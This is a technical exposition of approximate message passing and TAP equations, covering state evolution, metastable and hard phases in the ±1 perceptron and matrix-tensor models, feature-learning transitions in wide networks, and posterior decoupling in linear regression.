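1. Compute the leading unit eigenvector $u$ of $J$ and choose its sign. Set $h^0=\sqrt{N\lambda(\lambda-1)}\,u$, $r_0=\lambda-1$ and $m^{-1}=h^0/\lambda$.
2. For $t=0,1,2,\dots$ compute $m_i^t=\eta(h_i^t,r_t)$ and $v_i^t=\partial_h\eta(h_i^t,r_t)$ for every $i$.
3. Compute $q_t=\frac1N\sum_i(m_i^t)^2$ and $b_t=\frac\lambda N\sum_iv_i^t$.
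4. Set $h^{t+1}=Jm^t-b_tm^{t-1}$ and $r_{t+1}=\lambda q_t$.
5. Return to step 2 until $\frac1N\|m^{t}-m^{t-1}\|^2$ is small.

Each round requires one matrix-vector multiplication. *Posterior Sampling in High Dimension via Diffusion Processes* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) starts the same way but computes $r_t$ and $b_t$ in advance with a scalar recursion, whose values agree with the empirical averages for large $N$. If the prior has non-zero mean, the iteration can start from the prior mean instead of an eigenvector.

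The choice $m^{-1}=h^0/\lambda$ comes from the TAP equations for a Gaussian prior, which uses only the variance of the entries. For this prior, $\eta(h,r)=h/(1+r)$ and $1-q=1/\lambda$, so the equations reduce to $Jh=(1+\lambda)h$. For $\lambda>1$, the largest eigenvalue of $J$ converges to $1+\lambda$, so the leading eigenvector solves this equation in the limit. The spectral start $h^0$ is therefore the TAP solution for the Gaussian prior, and $h^0/\lambda$ is the corresponding posterior mean. *TAP free energy, spin glasses, and variational inference* writes the iteration with $m^{-1}=0$, which leaves an extra $(1-q_0)h^0$ in the first field.

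In a generalised linear model the examples also have cavity activations, so there are two corrections:

$$\omega^t=\frac{\Phi m^t}{\sqrt N}-V_t\,g^{t-1},\qquad h^{t}=\frac{\Phi^{\top}g^t}{\sqrt N}+r_t\,m^t,\qquad m^{t+1}=\eta(h^t,r_t).$$

Here $g_\mu^t=g(y_\mu,\omega_\mu^t,V_t)$ is the output function, $V_t$ is the average variance of the weights at step $t$, and $r_t=\frac1N\sum_\mu(g_\mu^t)^2$. For a prior of mean zero, the iteration starts from $m^0=0$, $V_0=\rho$ and $g^{-1}=0$. The first correction turns trained activations into cavity activations, and the second adds back each weight's own contribution to the predictions. As a check, a fixed point for linear regression with a Gaussian prior satisfies $y-\Phi m/\sqrt N=\Delta g$ and $m=\Phi^\top g/\sqrt N$. These are the equations of ridge regression, whose solution is the exact posterior mean.

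### State evolution

Substituting the data into the AMP step for the matrix gives

$$h_i^{t+1}=\lambda x_i^*\,\frac1N\sum_jx_j^*m_j^t+\sqrt{\frac\lambda N}\sum_jZ_{ij}m_j^t-b_tm_i^{t-1}.$$

If the noise were drawn afresh at each step, the second term would be Gaussian with variance $\frac\lambda N\|m^t\|^2$ and no correction would be needed. But the algorithm reuses the same noise, so $m_j^t$ already depends on $Z_{ij}$ through $m_i^{t-1}$. The Onsager term removes this dependence to leading order. The rigorous argument, which goes back to Bolthausen, uses the fact that after $t$ steps the iterates depend on the noise matrix only through its products with $t$ vectors. Conditioned on these products, a Gaussian matrix still behaves like a fresh Gaussian matrix in the directions orthogonal to those vectors.

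Suppose that $h^t$ is distributed as $r_tx^*+\sqrt{r_t}\,z$. The new signal coefficient is then $\lambda\,\mathbb E[x^*\eta]$ and the new variance is $\lambda\,\mathbb E[\eta^2]$. The one-variable Nishimori identity makes them equal, and with $\psi$ the free entropy of the effective scalar channel,

$$q_t=2\psi'(r_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=\lambda q_t .$$

State evolution alternates between the updates $r=\lambda q$ and $q=2\psi'(r)$ without damping. Its fixed points are exactly the stationary points of $\varphi(q,r)$, because these two equations are also the stationarity conditions. State evolution works the same way for generalised linear models, alternating between their two scalar equations. If there are several fixed points, the one a run reaches depends on where it starts.

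For $\pm1$ entries at $\lambda=2$ with the spectral start, state evolution gives:

| step $t$ | $r_t$ | $q_t$ | error $1-q_t$ | wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.581 | 0.419 | 14.7% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.598 | 0.402 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.608 | 0.392 | 13.7% |
| limit | 1.24 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 13.3% |

The signs at step 0 are those of the eigenvector, so using the fact that the entries are $\pm1$ corrects about one in six of the eigenvector's sign errors.

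Montanari also gives the joint law of the iterates, in which the noise in $h^s$ and $h^t$ has covariance $\min(r_s,r_t)$. Successive fields therefore behave like one measurement that becomes more precise, and $\frac1N\|m^{t+1}-m^t\|^2$ tends to $q_{t+1}-q_t$. In the run above, the first change should be about $0.03$. A much larger change suggests a wrong index or coefficient in the code, a wrong model, or too small an $N$.

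The theorem holds for any fixed number of steps as $N\to\infty$. Later work extends it to about $N^\delta$ steps for some small $\delta>0$, but neither result guarantees that the iteration converges on a single finite matrix.

### Reading the output and comparing it with samples

A converged run returns a field $h_i$, a mean $m_i$ and a variance $v_i$ for each unknown, along with the common $r$. The field and $r$ determine the whole predicted marginal, $P(x_i=x\mid Y)\propto P_X(x)\,e^{h_ix-rx^2/2}$. For $\pm1$ entries, $h_i$ is half the log-odds of $x_i=+1$. Li computes the log-odds from $h_i$ rather than from $\mathrm{artanh}\,m_i$, because $\mathrm{artanh}$ magnifies small errors in means close to $\pm1$.

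Monte Carlo sampling gives an independent check. The usual method is Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time from its distribution given the others. One takes $S$ well-separated states of the chain and, for a symmetric prior, flips the sign of each state whose inner product with $m$ is negative.

- The average of $x_i$ over the samples should match $m_i$ with standard error $\sqrt{v_i/S}$. Averaged over $i$, sampling noise alone produces a squared difference of $(1-q)/S$ for $\pm1$ entries, or $0.0038$ at $\lambda=2$ with 100 samples.
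- The overlap of two samples and the overlap of a sample with $m$ should both be close to $q$.
- The sampled average of $\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j$ should match $h_i+\lambda(1-q)m_i$, not $h_i$. The average of $\tanh\big(\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j\big)$ should match $m_i$, and it is less noisy than the average of $x_i$.

If TAP and the chain disagree, TAP may still be correct, because the chain may not have reached the posterior. Montanari and Wu noted that proofs that such chains mix quickly on the $\pm1$ matrix covered only $\lambda<\frac1{16}$, far below the point where the data become informative. Li cites a 2026 result that holds for every fixed $\lambda$ but requires an additional strong, direct measurement of every unknown.

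Li's sampler avoids the difficulty by using TAP to propose whole vectors. It guesses a number of signs proportional to $\log N$ at random, then draws each remaining sign from its TAP marginal given the signs already drawn. Let $Q$ be the resulting distribution and $P$ the posterior. A Metropolis step moves from the current vector $x$ to a proposal $x'$ with probability $\min\{1,P(x')Q(x)/[P(x)Q(x')]\}$, in which $Z$ cancels. These steps correct the errors of the TAP marginals, and the number of steps stays polynomial in $N$ because those errors are small.

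### How accurate the TAP equations are

*TAP free energy, spin glasses, and variational inference* gave the first rigorous confirmation for an inference problem in 2018. It shows that for $\lambda$ above some large constant, every stationary point whose TAP free energy is below a certain level yields the posterior mean of $x_ix_j$, with an average squared error that vanishes as $N$ grows. The proof bounds the expected number of stationary points. It gives no rate for the decay of the error and leaves open whether gradient descent would find such a point.

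*Sudakov-Fernique post-AMP, and a new proof of the local convexity* (2022) shows that, after enough AMP steps, the TAP free energy is strongly convex in a small ball around the iterate and has exactly one stationary point there. One can therefore run a few steps of AMP and then switch to ordinary descent, which converges for a fixed matrix.

Li's analysis builds on this convexity and gives a rate for every fixed $\lambda>1$. Once the true signs of order $\log N$ entries are known, the sum of squared errors in the TAP log-odds of the remaining entries is, outside rare events, at most a constant on average. The log-odds of a single entry are then off by about $1/\sqrt N$ up to a constant factor, or roughly $0.01$ at $N=10{,}000$. A Monte Carlo check at $\lambda=2$ would need several thousand independent samples to detect an error of that size.

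For linear regression, the sharpest results are those of Liu and Yu (2026), in *TAP Accuracy Below the Fluctuation Scale and Universal Posterior Geometry*. Their teacher is uniform on the sphere $\|x\|^2=N$, and the model is matched. In the notation used here, their TAP function is

$$f(a)=-\frac1{2\Delta N}\Big\|y-\frac{\Phi a}{\sqrt N}\Big\|^2-\frac\alpha2\ln\Big(1+\frac V\Delta\Big)+\frac12\ln V,\qquad V=1-\frac{\|a\|^2}N .$$

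Naive mean field would have $V/\Delta$ in place of the logarithm $\ln(1+V/\Delta)$, and this is the entire Onsager correction.

Liu and Yu prove that the maximum of $f$ differs from the free entropy of the actual dataset by order $1/N$. Both quantities fluctuate between datasets by order $1/\sqrt N$ around their common limit, and that order is sharp. With $N=10{,}000$, the free entropy varies by roughly $0.01$ between datasets, while the TAP value differs from it by roughly $0.0001$. Every global maximiser of $f$ also lies within a bounded distance of the posterior mean, so its squared error per weight relative to that mean is of order $1/N$.

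The results hold for every fixed noise level $\Delta>0$, whereas earlier work by Qiu and Sen covered only high noise. The data matrix can have dependent entries, provided its largest singular value stays bounded after normalisation and two averages over its spectrum approach those of a random matrix at stated rates. Matrices with independent entries and a finite fourth moment satisfy these conditions. The ratio $M/N$ must approach its limit with an error of at most order $1/\sqrt N$, and the formula must use the actual ratio because using the limit would add an error as large as the fluctuations.

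The spherical prior makes this an easy case. A Gaussian vector has almost constant length, so the posterior mean is close to the ridge estimator, which has a closed form, and the proof works by comparison with that estimator. No part of the proof carries over directly to $\pm1$ weights, and Liu and Yu list other priors and likelihoods as open. They also study the global maximiser of $f$, but $f$ can fail to be concave, so an algorithm may stop at another point. Ding and Sun have conjectured an equally accurate TAP formula for perceptrons with $\pm1$ weights.

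### Noise with correlated entries

The coefficient $\lambda(1-q)$ comes from $\sum_kJ_{ik}^2v_k$, which assumes that the entries of the noise matrix are independent. A rotationally invariant matrix has uniformly random eigenvectors but can have any spectrum, and its entries are then generally dependent. The back-reaction also travels along longer loops, and the R-transform of the spectrum adds them all up. Let $G(z)$ be the average of $1/(z-\text{eigenvalue})$ over the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix. Then

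$$R(s)=G^{-1}(s)-\frac1s,\qquad \bar h_i=\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-R(\chi)\,m_i,$$

where $\chi$ is the average posterior variance. For couplings made of independent Gaussian noise $R(s)=\lambda s$, which restores $\lambda(1-q)$. Çakmak and Opper (2020), in *Analysis of Bayesian Inference Algorithms by the Dynamical Functional Approach*, point out that naive mean field amounts to replacing $R(\chi)$ by $R(0)$. They also construct an iteration for matched models that needs no memory of earlier steps, and derive its rate of convergence. It converges locally when $R'(\chi)$ times the average squared variance is below 1. For independent Gaussian noise this condition reads $\lambda\,\mathbb E[v^2]<1$, the same as for the scalar iteration.

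When a signal is hidden in such noise, the couplings are no longer proportional to the data. Barbier and colleagues, in their work on structured noise, find that one must first apply a function $\mathcal J$, chosen according to the noise distribution, to the eigenvalues of $Y$. With a prior of variance one, the field strength satisfies $r=-R_{\mathcal J(Z)}(1-q)$, where $R_{\mathcal J(Z)}$ is the R-transform of the same function applied to the noise matrix $Z$. The equation $q=\mathbb E[x^*\langle x\rangle_r]$ is unchanged. For Gaussian noise, $R_{\mathcal J(Z)}(s)=\lambda s-\lambda$, which gives $r=\lambda q$ as before. Their TAP iteration reaches the error that the replica formula predicts. With a suitable initialization, it also came close to the prediction on covariance matrices from human genetic data with planted signals, although that noise is not rotationally invariant.

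## Choosing among several fixed points

The equations for $q$ and $r$ can have several solutions at the same $\lambda$ or $\alpha$. The formula $\sup_q\inf_r\varphi$ selects the one with the largest free entropy, because vectors near that solution dominate the normalising constant $Z$. Vectors $x$ whose overlap with the teacher is close to a solution $q_a$ contribute about $e^{N\varphi_a}$ to $Z$, where $\varphi_a$ is the potential at that solution. If two solutions differ by $0.01$ in $\varphi$ and $N=10{,}000$, the vectors near the solution with the larger $\varphi$ contribute $e^{100}$ times as much as those near the other, so practically every student is one of them. For generalised linear models, Barbier and colleagues prove that the overlap between a student and the teacher converges to the maximiser wherever the maximiser is unique, which is the case for almost every $\alpha$.

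AMP, started without information, follows state evolution upwards from $q=0$ or a tiny positive value and stops at the first stable fixed point it reaches, whether or not that point has the largest free entropy $\varphi$. If another fixed point has a larger $\varphi$, AMP's error stays above the optimum however long it runs.

### Stability and spinodals

Combining the two updates of state evolution gives a recursion for $q$ alone:

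$$q_{t+1}=T(q_t),\qquad T(q)=2\psi'\big(2G'(q)\big),\qquad T'(q)=4\,\psi''(r)\,G''(q).$$

Close to a solution, each iteration multiplies the distance to it by $T'(q)$. In matched inference this slope is never negative, so a solution is stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. Stable solutions are local maxima of the potential as a function of $q$ alone, and the minimum between two neighbouring maxima is an unstable solution.

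As $\alpha$ changes, a stable solution and a neighbouring unstable one can merge and vanish at a point where $T'(q)=1$, called a spinodal. Typically, a solution with large $q$ appears at one spinodal and the solution with small $q$ disappears at another, at larger $\alpha$. Both are stable in between. At some intermediate $\alpha$ their free entropies cross, and the overlap of the posterior jumps from one solution to the other in a first-order transition. The solution with the smaller free entropy is metastable, like water that is still liquid below its freezing point.

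In one of Barbier and colleagues' examples, the weights are $\pm1$ and the label is $\mathrm{sign}(|z|-K)$, with $K=0.6745$ so that both labels are equally likely. The label does not depend on the sign of $z$, so $q=0$ is a solution. At this solution the student knows nothing about the next label, so each label has entropy $\ln2$ and $\varphi=-\alpha\ln2$. Perfect learning has $\varphi=-\ln2$, as for any noiseless rule with $\pm1$ weights. The two values are equal at $\alpha=1$. Perfect learning is impossible at smaller $\alpha$, because identifying one of $2^N$ weight vectors takes at least $N$ binary labels.

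An algorithm needs more examples. For a prior with mean zero and variance one, and an output that ignores the sign of $z$, the solution $q=0$ is stable as long as

$$\alpha\sum_y\frac{\big(\mathbb E_z[(z^2-1)\,P_{\rm out}(y\mid z)]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_z[P_{\rm out}(y\mid z)]}<1 .$$

In this example the expectation in the numerator is $\pm0.429$ and each label has probability $\frac12$, so the sum is $0.735$ and $q=0$ remains stable up to $\alpha=1.36$. Barbier and colleagues find that AMP learns the rule perfectly only above $\alpha\approx1.566$.

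If one observes $|z|$ itself, the sum is $\mathbb E(z^2-1)^2=2$, and AMP does no better than guessing until $\alpha=\frac12$. When only a fraction $\rho$ of the vector's entries is non-zero and there is no noise, the measurements contain enough information to recover the vector if $\alpha>\rho$, with or without their signs. The $\alpha$ that AMP needs tends to zero with $\rho$ if the signs are observed, but is always at least $\frac12$ if they are not.

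### The perceptron with ±1 weights

For the sign perceptron with $\pm1$ weights, write $u=\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\,z$ and let $H$ be the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, as before. The two equations are

$$q=\mathbb E\tanh\big(r+\sqrt r\,z\big),\qquad r=\frac{\alpha\,J(q)}{1-q},\qquad J(q)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{e^{-u^2}}{2\pi\,H(u)H(-u)}\right],$$

and the potential is

$$\varphi=2\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[H(u)\ln H(u)\big]-\frac{rq}2+\mathbb E\ln\cosh\big(r+\sqrt r\,z\big)-\frac r2 .$$

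Perfect learning corresponds to $q\to1$ and $r\to\infty$. The first term of $\varphi$ then vanishes, because a student who knows the teacher can predict every label. For large $r$, the average of $\ln\cosh$ tends to $r-\ln2$, so the other terms add up to $\frac{r(1-q)}2-\ln2$. Since $1-q$ falls roughly like $e^{-r/2}$, the product $r(1-q)$ vanishes and

$$\varphi=-\ln2\approx-0.693 .$$

This solution is stable at every $\alpha>0$. Near $q=1$ the second equation gives $r\approx0.72\,\alpha/\sqrt{1-q}$, which is so large that the next value of $1-q$ is exponentially small.

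The partial solutions are easiest to find by choosing $r$, computing $q$ from the first equation, and then computing $\alpha=r(1-q)/J(q)$ from the second. One sweep over $r$ gives all the solutions with $q<1$, including the unstable ones, without iteration.

| $r$ | $q$ | $\alpha$ | $\varphi$ | error of the majority of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.981 | −0.578 | 23.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.680 | 1.221 | −0.684 | 19.1% |
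| 1.6 | 0.701 | 1.257 | −0.698 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 0.769 | 1.369 | −0.739 | 16.0% |
| 3.25 | 0.893 | 1.493 | −0.777 | 10.6% |
| 5 (unstable) | 0.962 | 1.366 | −0.755 | 6.3% |

The free entropy of the partial solution crosses $-0.693$ between the second and third rows. Its slope in $\alpha$ is minus the entropy of a new label, about $-0.40$ here, so the crossing is at $1.221+0.0095/0.40\approx1.245$. Further down the table, $\alpha$ rises to a maximum of $1.493$ near $r=3.3$ and then decreases. This maximum is the spinodal, above which the partial solution does not exist.

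Barbier and colleagues give $1.249$ and $1.493$ for these two numbers. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives $1.245$ for the first, in agreement with the calculation above, and *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) gives $1.492$ for the second. A numerical error of $0.0016$ in $\varphi$ is enough to move the crossing from $1.245$ to $1.249$.

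At the transition the overlap jumps from $0.69$ to 1, and the smallest achievable error on new inputs drops from about 19% to zero. Just before the transition, a new label still carries $0.39$ nats, or $0.57$ bits. Because the labels are a deterministic function of the weights, $-\varphi$ is the information per weight that the labels provide about the teacher. The transition occurs when $-\varphi$ reaches $\ln2$, or one bit per weight, which is enough to specify the teacher completely. In the example with $|z|$, every label carries a full bit until the transition, which therefore occurs at $\alpha=1$.

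The sum $\varphi+\ln2$ is also the logarithm of the number of weight vectors that agree with all the labels, divided by $N$. At $\alpha=0.981$ it is $0.115$, so about $e^{115}$ vectors remain when $N=1000$. Above $\alpha=1.245$ it is negative at the partial solution, so a typical dataset leaves no consistent vector except the teacher. AMP can still converge to the partial solution there, but the marginals it returns then don't correspond to any set of consistent vectors.

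### Impossible, hard and easy regions

Below $\alpha=1.245$, perfect learning is impossible, whatever the computing time, and AMP is optimal because the partial solution it reaches dominates the posterior. Between $1.245$ and $1.493$, the labels determine the teacher, but AMP stops at the partial solution. Barbier and colleagues call this the hard phase. Above $1.493$, the recursion reaches $q=1$ and perfect learning is easy, although just above this boundary the recursion slows down near where the partial solution used to be, for a number of steps that grows like $1/\sqrt{\alpha-1.493}$.

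For a general model, we can locate the regions by running the recursion described earlier from two starting points, one near zero and one just below the maximum $q=\rho$. AMP is optimal where the two runs reach the same limit. Otherwise, the solution with the largest $\varphi$ gives the optimal error, and the limit of the run started near zero gives the error of AMP.

The upper run must start very close to the maximum. In the perceptron at $\alpha=1.245$, the unstable solution is at $q\approx0.977$, so a run from $q=0.9$ converges to the partial solution and misses the perfect one. At $\alpha=0.5$, the run must start above $q\approx0.999$.

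### Why the noisy ±1 matrix has no hard region

For the noisy matrix with $\pm1$ entries, the function $F$ in the cavity equation $q=F(\lambda q)$ is concave. The non-zero solution exists only for $\lambda>1$, where $q=0$ is unstable, so two stable solutions never coexist. The transition and both spinodals coincide at $\lambda=1$, and AMP with a spectral start is optimal above and below this value.

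With camps of unequal size this can change. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the people is in the smaller camp, and give the two camps values with mean zero and variance one. With $\kappa=\mathbb E[x^3]$ the third moment of the prior, the expansion near zero becomes

$$F(u)=u-\Big(1-\frac{\kappa^2}2\Big)u^2+\dots,\qquad \kappa^2=\frac{(1-2p)^2}{p(1-p)} .$$

If $\kappa^2>2$, which means $p<0.211$, the curve bends upwards. For $\lambda$ slightly below 1, there is then a small unstable solution and a larger stable one. The stable solution has positive free entropy, while $q=0$ has zero. The overlap therefore jumps at some $\lambda<1$. Between that point and $\lambda=1$, the camps can be inferred from the data, but AMP started without information does not find them.

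A second source of data can also produce a hard region. Keep the noisy matrix, take Gaussian entries $x_i^*$ of variance 1, and add a noisy three-way table

$$T_{ijk}=\frac{\sqrt\mu}N\,x_i^*x_j^*x_k^*+\text{noise},\qquad i<j<k .$$

This is the matrix-tensor model. There are about $N^3/6$ entries, each with signal-to-noise ratio $\mu/N^2$, and they add $\mu q^3/12$ to $G(q)$. The equations become

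$$r=\lambda q+\frac\mu2q^2,\qquad q=\frac r{1+r} .$$

For small $q$ the table contributes only at order $q^2$, so $q=0$ remains stable up to $\lambda=1$ however large $\mu$ is. At $\mu=6$ the non-zero solutions satisfy $\lambda+3q=1/(1-q)$ and appear at $\lambda=0.464$. The stable one has a larger free entropy than $q=0$ from $\lambda=0.542$, where the Bayes-optimal overlap jumps to $0.53$. An uninformed AMP run stays at zero until $\lambda=1$ and then jumps to $q=\frac23$. The table therefore nearly halves the signal strength at which estimation becomes possible, but does not lower the threshold for uninformed AMP.

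### What the hard region shows about algorithms

A hard region is derived from state evolution, so it describes a limit of AMP. Barbier and colleagues call it a "formidable open question" whether the same limit applies to every efficient algorithm. They know of no efficient method that beats AMP in the hard phase of their models and tend to conjecture that none exists. A proof would have to cover typical random instances, so showing that a problem is hard in the worst case would not be enough.

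The conjecture needs qualification, because some noiseless problems have an algebraic structure that message passing does not use. Consider linear regression with $\pm1$ weights and no noise at all. The fixed points satisfy

$$\alpha=r\,\mathbb E\big[1-\tanh(r+\sqrt r\,z)\big],$$

whose right side never exceeds about $0.48$. Below $\alpha=0.48$ AMP therefore stops at a partial solution. Yet the free entropy of perfect learning is infinite here, and a single real-valued measurement already determines all $N$ weights, since no two of the $2^N$ possible sums are equal. Lattice basis reduction, a method from computational number theory, recovers the weights from that one measurement in polynomial time, provided that the numbers are known to the order of $N^2$ binary digits. Noise that is not exponentially small defeats it. Parity equations are a similar case, where Gaussian elimination succeeds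 as long as no equation is wrong.

In the same regression with noise variance $\Delta$, two stable solutions coexist for some $\alpha$ only if $\Delta$ is below about $0.10$. With more noise, there is a single solution and AMP is optimal at every $\alpha$.

Other algorithms can have different boundaries. For the $\pm1$ perceptron, *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four methods that find a weight vector consistent with the labels, at least outside a window of $\alpha$ from about $1.0$ to $1.5$. They therefore struggle even below $1.245$, where exponentially many consistent vectors exist. One explanation, from replica calculations, is that the typical consistent vectors are isolated from one another. Earlier researchers, cited by Barbier and colleagues, found metastable states up to at least $\alpha\approx1.628$ and speculated that Gibbs sampling would not learn perfectly below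 that value, whereas AMP succeeds from $1.493$.

### Universal and specialised solutions in wide networks

Recent work on neural networks finds the same competition between solutions. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, study a teacher with one hidden layer (and deeper ones),

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^kv_i\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

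where $x$ is a random input of dimension $d$, $w_i$ are the weights of hidden neuron $i$, $v_i$ is its output weight, which they call its readout, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The width $k$ is proportional to $d$, and the number of examples $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, like the number of weights. In most experiments $k=d/2$ and the labels contain Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta=0.1$.

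They expand $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian inputs. With this much data a student learns the linear part of the teacher perfectly. It also learns something about the quadratic part, which depends only on one $d\times d$ matrix built from all the neurons. The higher terms act as noise unless the individual neurons of the student align with those of the teacher. The order parameter for this alignment is the overlap $Q(v)$ between student and teacher neurons with readout $v$. If $\sigma$ is odd, as $\tanh$ is, the quadratic part is absent, and the field strength for those neurons is

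$$r(v)=\frac{n}{kd}\;\frac{v^2\,g'(Q(v))}{\Delta+g(1)-\mathbb E_v[v^2g(Q(v))]},$$

where $g$ is a power series that starts with the cubic term. Since $g'(Q)$ is of order $Q^2$, the solution $Q=0$ is stable however large $n/d^2$ is, just as for the three-way table.

Barbier and colleagues call the solution with $Q=0$ universal, because its error does not depend on the distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. They reach it by starting the recursion from zero. Starting near $Q=1$ gives the specialised solution, in which the neurons align. For readouts that take several values, they also start with only the neurons above some readout strength aligned, and keep the fixed point with the largest free entropy. Neurons with strong readouts specialise first. With four equally frequent readouts, $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$, there are two transitions, and for the activation $\tanh(2x)$ the second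 is near $n/d^2=5$.

Simulations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to make long moves, found both solutions. Runs started at the teacher, with $d=200$, reproduced the error of the specialised solution, even where this solution is only metastable according to the theory. Runs started at random dropped quickly to the error of the universal solution and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with $d$ before leaving. The tests used ReLU at $n/d^2=3$ with the four readouts and $\tanh(2x)$ at $n/d^2=2.5$ with equal readouts. Small systems can hide this slow escape. In *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), random starts at $d=150$ reached the specialised solution for $\tanh(2x)$ with equal readouts, but not for ReLU.

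ADAM, a standard variant of gradient descent, behaved similarly. That paper trained ReLU students at $n/d^2=5$ with very little noise, $\Delta=10^{-4}$. The predicted transitions are at $n/d^2=0.22$ for equal readouts, $0.12$ for readouts $\pm1$ and $0.02$ for Gaussian readouts, so in principle the data were far more than sufficient. For the first two kinds of readout, an exponential in $d$ fitted the number of updates needed to beat the universal solution better than a power law did. For Gaussian readouts the comparison was inconclusive. The evidence for a hard region is therefore strongest where many neurons have the same strength.

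In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, ADAM with ReLU and equal readouts plateaued at twice the universal error. This is the error of a single sample from the metastable state, since a posterior sample has twice the error of the posterior mean. A student with 500 hidden neurons, learning from a teacher with 100, reached $\frac65$ of the universal error, which is the error of an average over five samples, but it did not specialise. With $\tanh(2x)$, even a student as wide as the teacher came close to the universal error.

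The selection rule can pick the wrong solution if the free entropies are inaccurate. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, computed the free entropies of the two solutions with two different approximations and compared them. For ReLU with Gaussian weights, equal readouts and $\Delta=0.1$, it placed the transition at $n/d^2\approx5.54$. The later paper found that this method places transitions systematically later than simulations do, and replaced the two approximations with a single formula. For a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, an exact result shows that the universal solution is always the correct one, but when $k$ is smaller than about $d$ the new formula's numerical maximum lies at a positive overlap. The two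 free entropies differ by at most about 1%, so a small numerical error may be responsible.

### One transition per feature

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, treat readouts of very different sizes with a cavity argument that removes one hidden neuron, or feature, at a time. The other features act as additional noise on the labels. For activations without a quadratic part, the overlap $q_i$ of feature $i$ solves

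$$q_i=\arg\max_{0\le q<1}\big\{s_i\,g(q)+q+\ln(1-q)\big\},\qquad s_i=\frac{n}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\sum_jv_j^2\big[g(1)-g(q_j)\big],$$

where the readouts satisfy $\sum_iv_i^2=1$, and $\varepsilon$ is the optimal error on new inputs. The terms $q+\ln(1-q)$ are twice the cost of an overlap $q$ under a Gaussian prior, which appeared earlier in the potential for $q$ alone. The maximisation builds the selection rule into the equation for each feature.

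For example, the cubic activation $\sigma(x)=(x^3-3x)/\sqrt6$ has $g(q)=q^3$. A non-zero solution appears at $s=\frac43$, with $q=\frac12$. It becomes the maximum at $s\approx1.456$, where the overlap jumps from zero to about $0.65$. The solution $q=0$ never becomes unstable, so the recursion started from zero does not learn the feature at any fixed $s$. Nguyen and Barbier note that learning a single such feature is equivalent to estimating a vector from a noisy three-way table, a problem where researchers already expect efficient algorithms to recover less than the data determine.

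Since $s_i$ is proportional to $v_i^2$, the features pass the threshold one after another as $n$ grows, and the optimal error falls in steps. If $v_i\propto i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$, the number of learnable features grows like $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until it reaches $k$, and the error is proportional to that number times $d/n$. For $\beta=1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error. Once all the features are learnable, the error falls like $1/n$.

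Nguyen and Barbier compared the predicted overlaps and errors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at $d=200$ and $k=100$ and found close agreement. However, they started each chain with exactly the features that the theory predicts are learnable already set to the teacher's values. The experiment therefore confirms the size of the overlaps, but not the number of learnable features or that the posterior concentrates around this solution. They also checked that the equations had a single solution in every case they simulated, although in general there can be several.

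They also trained students with ADAM on teachers with $\beta=1$. A student with about as many neurons as there are learnable features followed the predicted power laws in $n$. At $n=2kd$, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower error than a full-width student, which also fitted features that the data cannot determine. With much more data, the weakest features, roughly 5% of the total, remained unlearned. This could be due to a higher threshold for efficient algorithms or to the training procedure, and the experiments do not show which.

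## When the posterior marginals decouple

The effective scalar channel describes the posterior marginal of a single unknown. Authors who write that a posterior "decouples" or "factorises" can mean any of three things:

- For any one unknown, $P(x_i\mid Y)$ is close to the posterior of the effective scalar channel.
- For any number $k$ of unknowns that stays fixed as $N$ grows, $P(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid Y)$ is close to $\prod_{i\le k}P(x_i\mid Y)$.
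- The whole posterior $P(x\mid Y)$ is close to $\prod_{i\le N}P(x_i\mid Y)$.

Decoupling here concerns a fixed number of unknowns. Even when it holds and every marginal takes its scalar form, the full posterior can be far from a product distribution.

### Weights that are independent in small groups but not all together

Linear regression with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 has a Gaussian posterior, so every dependence between weights is visible in its covariance matrix $C=(I+\Phi^\top\Phi/N\Delta)^{-1}$. The diagonal entries tend to the error $E$ of the regression fixed point, which is $0.618$ at $\alpha=\Delta=1$. The sum of all squared entries, $\|C\|^2$ (the squared Frobenius norm), follows from the same fixed point. Give the prior precision $t$ instead of 1, so that $E_t=1/(t+\alpha/(\Delta+E_t))$. The derivative $-dE_t/dt$ at $t=1$ equals $\|C\|^2/N$, and

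$$\frac{\|C\|^2}N\to\frac{E^2}{1-g},\qquad g=\frac{\alpha E^2}{(\Delta+E)^2}.$$

Here $g$ is the quantity that had to stay below 1 for removing one example to be safe. At $\alpha=\Delta=1$ it is $0.146$, so $\|C\|^2/N$ is $0.447$. The diagonal contributes $E^2=0.382$, and the remaining $0.065$ comes from each weight's covariances with the other weights, of which there are about $N$. A typical covariance between two weights is therefore $0.26/\sqrt N$, and a typical correlation is $0.41/\sqrt N$, which is $0.004$ at $N=10{,}000$.

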